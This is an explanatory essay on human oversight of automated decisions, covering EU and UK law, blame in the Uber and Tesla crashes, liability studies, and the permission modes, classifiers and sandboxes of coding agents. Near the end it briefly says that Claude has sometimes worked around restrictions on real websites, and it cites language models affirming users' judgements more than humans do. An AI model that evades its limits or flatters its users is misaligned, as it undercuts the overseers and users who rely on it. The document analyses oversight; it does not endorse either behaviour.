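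Some systems will remain exempt for longer. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14, which gives lenders a reason to avoid improving old software.

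The Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The title of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) lists the three regulations it changes, and the GDPR is not one of them. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate text in November 2025, including one that would let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead.

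### What a Spanish regulator expects

Providers also lack an official standard for what "effectively overseen" means in practice. Europe's standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, described it as under development in December 2025, and in July 2026 Data Protection Report (2026) wrote that the AI Act standards were still to come. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until then, they have to show that they comply without the help of that presumption.

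AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 treats human-in-command as necessary for every system, because somebody must hold ultimate responsibility and take the critical decisions. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop as well, even when the volume is high. It describes human-on-the-loop oversight as "not particularly recommended" in these cases, because the system may violate someone's rights before anyone can reverse what it did.

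The guide's main example is an insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, and a doctor checks it against the patient's blood readings and approves or adjusts it before the patient fills the pump. In the guide's other example, software proposes how much aid a family should receive and an official validates the amount.

The guide also asks for several practical measures:

- The provider should supply a "forced error" mode that produces deliberately wrong outputs in a test environment. It might propose an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood readings, to see whether the doctor notices, rejects it and enters the right one.
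- The system should record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did.
- The deployer should be able to deactivate the system immediately and should have a continuity plan for the work it was doing.
- Training should include an assessment of whether people have understood it, and staff should take particular care when a new version arrives.

The first two would help an organisation estimate whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add. AESIA would keep forced errors out of live use because a reviewer might miss one, making it a real mistake. This is sensible for insulin, but reviewers who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual.

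The general preference for approval is less convincing. A doctor can check one proposed dose, but a pump that adjusted itself every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each patient. AESIA also defines on-the-loop oversight as intervention after the action, which leaves out the veto window and makes the two forms look more different than they are.

### Is a watcher better than a signature?

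Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, read naturally, requires a person in the loop, but that an organisation could satisfy its wording with someone who rubber-stamps every output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, which they interpret as a role for someone outside the decision process who is prepared to monitor it and able to step in. Good monitoring under Article 14 may therefore protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require.

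A human signature can be worthless, and regulators do not accept worthless signatures under Article 22. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". According to those guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions. The SCHUFA ruling was also based on what actually determined the refusal rather than on the bank's formal role.

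As regulators apply it, Article 22 already requires more than a human's presence. Baum and Laux's contrast holds for the article's wording, as they acknowledge. In practice, Article 14 lists abilities that a provider must make possible before anyone uses the system, while under Article 22 a regulator often has to work out afterwards whether a particular reviewer actually reviewed the decision.

Monitoring does not replace compliance with Article 22. If an overseer watches the lender's software and lets a refusal stand without considering it, the refusal is probably still "based solely on automated processing". The lender could fully satisfy Article 14 and still need to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions and give the applicant a way to reach a person.

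Which article protects an applicant better depends on what went wrong. Suppose an update makes the software refuse everyone who has moved house in the past year. Someone monitoring the refusal rate could spot this within days, while officers approving decisions one file at a time might each see a plausible refusal. But if the software has confused one applicant with a namesake who has large debts, the refusal rate will barely change. A reviewer who reads that file, or hears from the applicant, has a much better chance of catching the mistake.

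The two-person rule is also hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's view that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary link in the process. Article 14 makes both checkers necessary and calls the arrangement human oversight. Baum and Laux could reply that the checkers hold two roles at once, which their account allows. Even so, the legislators evidently thought an approval step could be a form of oversight.

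### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. According to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*, the old article was a near-total ban on significant decisions taken solely by machine, and section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. Organisations can now automate most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act's data protection provisions are in force, according to *Human review* by the ICO, the British regulator.

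Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define the phrase further. The regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

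Recruitment shows how demanding the test can be. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software scores them all, and a recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications. The recruiter is in the loop for those 50, but the software alone has rejected the other 950. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that involvement must extend to every candidate. It is also not enough for managers or psychologists to have helped configure the scores. Baum and Laux would count some limits set in advance as on-the-loop control, but under this guidance such limits do not make an individual rejection a human decision.

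Many employers seem not to realise when their decisions are solely automated. The regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on such decisions, according to a commentary published by Chambers. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved is unlikely to offer rejected candidates the safeguards they are owed. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law.

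People disagree about whether the looser rules are an improvement. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* includes the criticism that the Act "decimated" protection by removing the presumption against automated decisions. An argument for the Act is that organisations have less reason to pretend a person is deciding if they no longer need one at the end of the process to make it lawful. They could admit that the software decides and have the staff in that role handle challenges instead, though this would help only people who challenge a decision.

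Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), argues that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that Britain should strengthen its rules on automated decisions. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not simply one shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

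The committee's standard would be hard to meet. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who formed their own view first still gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's answers. Merely requiring reviewers to be independent would therefore achieve little.

The committee also found that British law applies to AI mainly when an organisation uses it, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Britain has no general equivalent of Article 14, which requires providers to build systems that people can oversee. A British employer can train its recruiters and give them full authority to reject a score, but if the supplier's software does not show how it calculated the score, they may have little basis for judging it. The committee wants legal duties at every stage, from design to use, and prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

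## Who answers when a decision is wrong

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, taking the blame for it or paying for the harm, and different people may do each. If the bank's software wrongly holds a company's payroll and an analyst approves the block, the bank will probably compensate the company, but the analyst may get a warning letter. Whether the analyst deserves it depends partly on the form of oversight, because each form gives people a different kind of control.

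### One question for each form

The analyst in the loop helped to cause the block, since it could not have taken effect without them. But to have really decided on it, the analyst also needed enough information to recognise the mistake, enough time to use that information, and the freedom to say no without risking their job. An analyst who saw only a risk score and had 72 seconds to act on it hardly made a decision, despite signing the block. In that case, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the screen and set the pace.

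Someone on the loop can be at fault for doing nothing. This seems to conflict with the causal test, since an analyst who lets a block stand has changed nothing, although Baum and Laux say that a watcher who deliberately leaves an output alone still certifies it. A lifeguard who ignores a struggling swimmer does not cause the drowning either, but is to blame because stepping in was the job and there was a fair chance to do it. For the analyst, a fair chance means a signal that comes early enough, a control that works and a watch that a person can keep. An analyst who slept through one clear alarm had that chance, but one who received 40 notices in the same minute did not.

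It is fairer to judge people in command by what they should have known, given the complaints, error figures and warnings within their reach. They rarely hear about any particular block, so judging them by what they actually knew would excuse nearly all of them. Analysts answer to a manager the next morning, but executives answer only if a board, regulator, court or parliament is able and willing to question them. The ministers behind Robodebt faced a royal commission about three years after the scheme ended.

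### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that no person wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society could refuse to use such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

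This argument overlooks that harm can be foreseeable even when a machine's individual actions are not. The bank cannot predict which customers its software will wrongly block, but it knows there will be some and can estimate how many. Someone can therefore answer for the decision to use an unpredictable machine. The gap in responsibility is also narrower for compensation than for blame, because a law can make an owner or manufacturer pay without proof of fault.

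The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would be blamed than that no one would be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, responded wrongly. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to the automation that had left them unprepared.

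These two worries are compatible, because when nobody seems to have had full control, people are tempted to blame whoever was closest to the machine.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions that are meant to prevent a responsibility gap:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
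- *Tracing*: a path leads from what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve a decision. The bank's software would fail the tracking condition if it blocked people because they had recently moved house, since nobody at the bank considers that a reason to refuse a payment. An analyst who approves blocks without understanding the score would not satisfy the tracing condition, though a well-informed head of fraud might. The conditions are less helpful for dividing blame. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so a company could train one employee thoroughly, put them beside the machine and trace responsibility no further.

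### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take control in an emergency, so she was a human on the loop.

The timings in the table come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

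| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around, and holds back braking for one second |
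| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. It had been about 107 metres away when it first detected her, and full braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it had little basis for predicting that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The harm was therefore foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted this sequence of errors.

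Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator heard no alert during that second. If braking within the software's limit could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

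That left Vasquez. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She glanced down 23 times in about the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records showed that her phone had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

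The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. By that estimate, Vasquez had a fair chance to respond, but she would have had none if she had relied on the car's alert, which came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

It is less clear whether anyone could have kept such a watch night after night. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Like Bainbridge, the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching for rare failures. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That describes a wandering mind, but she deserved some of the blame, because streaming a programme from start to finish also involves a choice and Uber's rules forbade using a phone at the wheel.

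Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. Each car had a camera that could be used to check on the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety.

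Its leaders should have known enough to act. Eighteen violations in less than a year, found through infrequent checks, suggested that others were going unnoticed.

### Who faced prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019)).

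In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds the NTSB's ranking of causes inexplicable. He argues that if repeating an uneventful route inevitably dulls a driver's vigilance, the NTSB should not have named the driver as the cause and the company as only a contributor. His objection is persuasive about the ranking but less so about Vasquez, given what she was doing. The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. But "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and a reader who reads only the probable cause statement will see only the driver blamed.

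In the criminal cases, too, only one person was held responsible. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said the police should investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said she'd had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a collision was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

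The Tempe crash does not fit either theory neatly. There was hardly a responsibility gap, because several people could have foreseen this kind of crash and made it less likely. The operator in Elish's crumple zone usually has limited control, whereas Vasquez could have taken the wheel at any moment. The result was still similar, because she alone took the criminal blame for a failure her employer had contributed to. The software failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed, but the software could respond to that reason only if it recognised someone as a pedestrian or correctly predicted their path. Tracing leads to Vasquez, but also to whoever approved the braking delay and whoever removed the second operator.

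*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. To answer that, a court would have to examine how the company designed the job as well as how the employee did it, but it has little occasion to do so after a guilty plea.

### A jury that divided the fault

A Florida jury considered the conduct of both the driver and Tesla in a case about a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

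In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee primarily responsible and put 33% of the fault on Tesla. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which drew on reporting by the American site Electrek. Like Vasquez, McGee was on the loop and was not watching the road. The civil jury could divide the fault by percentages, whereas the prosecutors in Arizona had to decide separately whether to charge each party with a crime.

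Electrek argues that the verdict matters mainly because jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and considered how the company had marketed Autopilot, and less because of its size. How a company describes its system affects how closely people watch it, so a maker that encourages drivers to rely on a system shares the blame when they do. Because Uber settled, no civil jury weighed its decisions against Vasquez's.

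The verdict may still be thrown out or reduced. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber wants the verdict vacated, arguing in its brief that it would wrongly force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the compensation is $43 million, that cap would reduce punitive damages to about $129 million.

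The punitive award is the easiest part to attack. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because Tesla did nothing reprehensible and the driver was mainly at fault. But the driver's larger share of the fault does not settle how badly Tesla behaved. A company with a third of the fault for one crash may have taken the same risk with every car it sold, and punitive damages exist partly to deter that.

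A Florida bill would have allowed punitive damages against makers of advanced driving systems only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. If other legislatures adopt similar limits, drivers will carry more of the blame for systems whose design they cannot change.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

An approver can also face blame for overruling a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

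The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. Just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Telling jurors how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong reduced the share from half to a third when both had missed the bleed. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it doesn't.

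Blaming the radiologist more when the AI was right is partly reasonable, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to get the answer right. But jurors see only the cases that ended in harm, not the many false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed. A radiologist who follows every alarm to avoid lawsuits will send healthy people for further tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong push radiologists to agree, and patients bear the anxiety and discomfort.

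Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises a follow-up with 282 participants that changed only how the radiologist worked. When the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did, though the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors seem to judge radiologists less harshly when they can see more effort. But in the heart-sound experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not make physicians more accurate. If the same is true of brain scans, adding a second reading could reduce a hospital's legal risk without catching more bleeds.

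These were short written cases, without opposing experts or jury deliberation, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. The general pattern has some support from Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor who had chosen a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

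The Americans rated the same dose about 0.4 points more reasonable, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. The ratings were 5.16 and 4.74 for the unusual dose, and 5.45 and 5.03 for the standard dose. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement raised the rating of the unusual dose by about three-quarters of a point but made no significant difference for the standard dose. Among other Germans, it raised the rating significantly only for the standard dose.

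Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That is good news if the AI's advice is sound. But it also means that doctors gain some legal protection by agreeing with the AI, which is a poor incentive for anyone whose job is to catch its mistakes. An employer could offset this incentive by promising to defend reviewers who overrule the AI and record their reason, even if they turn out to be wrong.

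### Does naming a human help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require human oversight. Green objects to relying on such oversight partly because, when a system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the human who was supposed to correct it. Having an overseer also helps them justify the system before any harm occurs.

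Green proposes that institutions answer first, by justifying an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Under such a rule, before removing the second operator, Uber would have had to show that one person could watch an almost uneventful road for hours, and outsiders would have questioned this before the NTSB did.

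This would put the burden on those with the most power over the system, but good tests of oversight are slow, especially when errors are rare. An agency could also satisfy a weak reviewer with a long report, and the requirement might delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. Its value depends on whether reviewers can refuse approval and sometimes do.

The strongest case for keeping a named human holds even if that person does not make decisions more accurate. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people in automated systems serve several purposes besides correcting errors, including protecting the dignity of those affected. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain a circumstance that the forms don't cover to a person who can understand what the loss means and change the outcome. A statistically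 better decision may still fail to respect that person's dignity if nobody can explain or reconsider it. When the official is named, the applicant also knows whom to challenge.

That argument supports giving a human real power over the decision. An official who can only read out the software's output offers no remedy and little dignity, and the pretence may be more insulting than a letter stating that the decision was automated. Green's demand for evidence could apply here too. An agency that keeps a human for appeals should show how often appeals change the result and whether people can reach that human without a lawyer.

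An official can be named to hear challenges, and to explain and reconsider the decision, without taking the blame for it. The agency can pay for the harm, and its leaders can answer for the system. Much of the unfairness in a moral crumple zone comes from giving all these jobs to the person with the least control.

Johann Laux assumes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies assume the same of politicians, so they limit their terms, divide their powers and let courts review their decisions. Laux applies this approach to overseers, who should have to justify what they do, serve for a limited period, share important decisions with others and have their own work reviewed. A hospital might rotate the doctors who check an AI's advice and have a second team examine a sample of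 their decisions. Such measures catch errors without singling out any overseer as careless. They would also spread responsibility across more people, which could make it harder to tell who should answer for a wrong decision unless each person has a distinct task.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the usual focus on one person and one machine is a mistake. Professionals develop their judgement by dealing with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, so their ability to oversee AI depends on those relationships too. An AI that sounds certain can make a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. A professional who gets used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from other people.

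The Tempe crash gives this view some support. The NTSB thought a second operator would have kept watch too and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. With a colleague in the next seat, she would have found it harder to watch a television programme at the wheel. On Banks's account, whoever removed an overseer's colleagues is partly responsible when the overseer, left alone, fails, but we still need to ask what the overseer did.

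### What to write down

Fair blame needs evidence from the time of the decision, before anyone knew how it would turn out.

| Form | What to record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | What the approver's screen showed, what they knew of the system's error rates, what else they checked, how long they took and how many cases they had that day | Whether the approver really decided |
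| On the loop | When the signal appeared, when the watcher responded, what other alarms were sounding and whether the control worked | Whether the watcher had a fair chance |
| In command | Who authorised the system and each later change, on what evidence, which warnings reached them and what they did about them | What the leaders should have known |

Organisations tend to keep better records of their operators than of their managers. The NTSB could establish that Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, but not how often Uber's managers had checked their operators' recordings, because the company kept a record only when it found a violation. Such uneven evidence will point towards the person at the wheel even if everyone interprets it honestly. A company that films its operators should also keep records of management decisions about them, such as a decision to halve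 their number.

Overseers who have to record more may start writing for a future judge when they should be looking at the case. Software can automatically log much of what is in the table, including the screen, the times and the caseload, so the approver only has to add a sentence of reasons. Leaders have more time to record their decisions because they have fewer of them to record.

The records also have to be kept for years. Prosecutors charged Vasquez two and a half years after the crash, and the Florida case took more than six years to reach a jury. Logs kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been gone long before either case.

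## Choosing and combining the forms, with software agents as the example

An organisation rarely has to choose one form of oversight for a whole system. It can require approval for some decisions, let others go ahead under supervision, and keep the power to withdraw the system in either case. Six conditions mostly determine which form suits each kind of decision.

| Condition | In the loop fits when | On the loop fits when | In command matters most when |
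|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Someone can examine each one | There are too many to approve, but people can answer the alarms | One flaw would repeat across all of them |
| Time before harm | The decision can wait for a person | People can notice a fault and stop it first | Harm comes before anyone could react |
| Reversibility | The action is hard to undo | People can undo most mistakes | Nobody could repair the damage the system might do |
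| Stakes | One mistake could be serious | One mistake does little harm | Small harms add up or keep falling on the same people |
| Can a person see the error? | Yes, in the single case, using independent evidence | Yes, as a change in the running system | Only by comparing many cases or asking those affected |
| Is the system's purpose in dispute? | No | No | Yes |

Somebody has to be in command of every system, so the last column describes the cases where approval and monitoring can do least.

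A single condition can rule a form out, so the answers should not be added up like scores. Even an approver who would recognise every error cannot help if the decision has to be made before they can review it. If an action is both irreversible and too urgent to wait, neither an approval step nor monitoring will prevent the harm. The people in command then have to restrict the system, slow it down or do without it.

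Making better individual decisions does not settle a dispute about an AI system's purpose. If parents object to a school using AI to mark essays at all, having a teacher approve every mark will not satisfy them.

### Less oversight, more testing

Under the EU's 2019 guidelines, the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system, "the more extensive ...". This wording comes from *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which the European Commission welcomed the guidelines. The rule applies "all other things being equal", but the stakes often differ. In the Commission's example, software that suggests an unsuitable book does much less harm than software that misdiagnoses cancer, so it may need less supervision.

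An example shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, so 2% of all decisions still go out wrong. If the organisation drops the review, it has to cut the system's own error rate from 5% to 2%, and confirm the cut by testing, to leave people no worse off. This ignores any correct decisions that the reviewers used to overturn. Stricter governance might mean tighter limits on what the system can do, or more frequent audits.

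The rule is hard to apply to AI agents. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers. Limits on what the agent can access therefore have to guard against some of the behaviour that testing misses.

### Permissions in coding agents

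Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read and write files and run commands on a computer. Both let users choose how much of the agent's work needs their approval.

The simplest control is the approval prompt. Until August 2026, Claude Code stopped by default for approval before writing any file or running any command on the command line. This was cautious, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that it kept people from starting a large task and leaving it to run.

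Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, an automated check meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Codex has a similar option, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a second AI agent, instead of the user, approves or denies the first agent's requests to go beyond its limits.

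Users can also set limits in advance. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can technically do and when it has to ask for approval. A typical configuration confines the agent to a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run routine commands, and requires approval for anything beyond it. Under the least restrictive combination, the agent has full access and never stops for approval.

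In Claude Code, users can approve or forbid particular tools beforehand, and the forbidden ones stay blocked even in the mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, whereas an instruction in a prompt only influences what the model tries. This difference matters because Claude has sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites.

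The causal test shows which form of oversight each control provides.

| Control | If the person does nothing | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The action waits | In the loop |
| Approval of a plan | The work does not start | In the loop for the plan, but not for each step |
| Interruption | The agent carries on | On the loop, live |
| Rules and sandboxes | The agent acts within them | On the loop, through limits set in advance |
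| Automatic approval | Any action that passes the check goes ahead | On the loop if the user can step in before harm occurs, otherwise out of the loop for that action |
| Organisation-wide settings | The settings apply to everyone's sessions | In command, if the people who choose them can also refuse the tool |

Automatic approval is easy to mistake for human-in-the-loop oversight because software checks each action before it happens. If the classifier wrongly passes a command that deletes a database in half a second, no human is in the loop for the deletion, and a user watching the screen has no time to intervene as a human on the loop.

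The form of oversight can also change within minutes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a keyboard shortcut that switches modes during a session, so a developer might approve each action while the agent works on a payment system and then let it tidy the documentation unattended. To know how closely its staff oversee their agents, an organisation therefore needs to look at what they do in practice as well as at the default mode.

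Organisations can combine several controls in one policy. OpenAI requires Codex to run inside a sandbox when its own staff use it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the agent can connect to expected websites, cannot connect to forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People tend to move away from approving each action as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still Claude Code's default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

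Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is a move from being in the loop to being on it.

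That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of careful monitoring. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users already had enough help to continue alone. Such interruptions may improve the work without preventing any harm. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance, and people who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes from the same figures that experienced users, who let about 91% of turns run without interruption, do not intervene much more often.

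People are unlikely to watch the longest turns from start to finish. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A developer who leaves during such a turn can read the results afterwards but cannot stop a bad action partway through.

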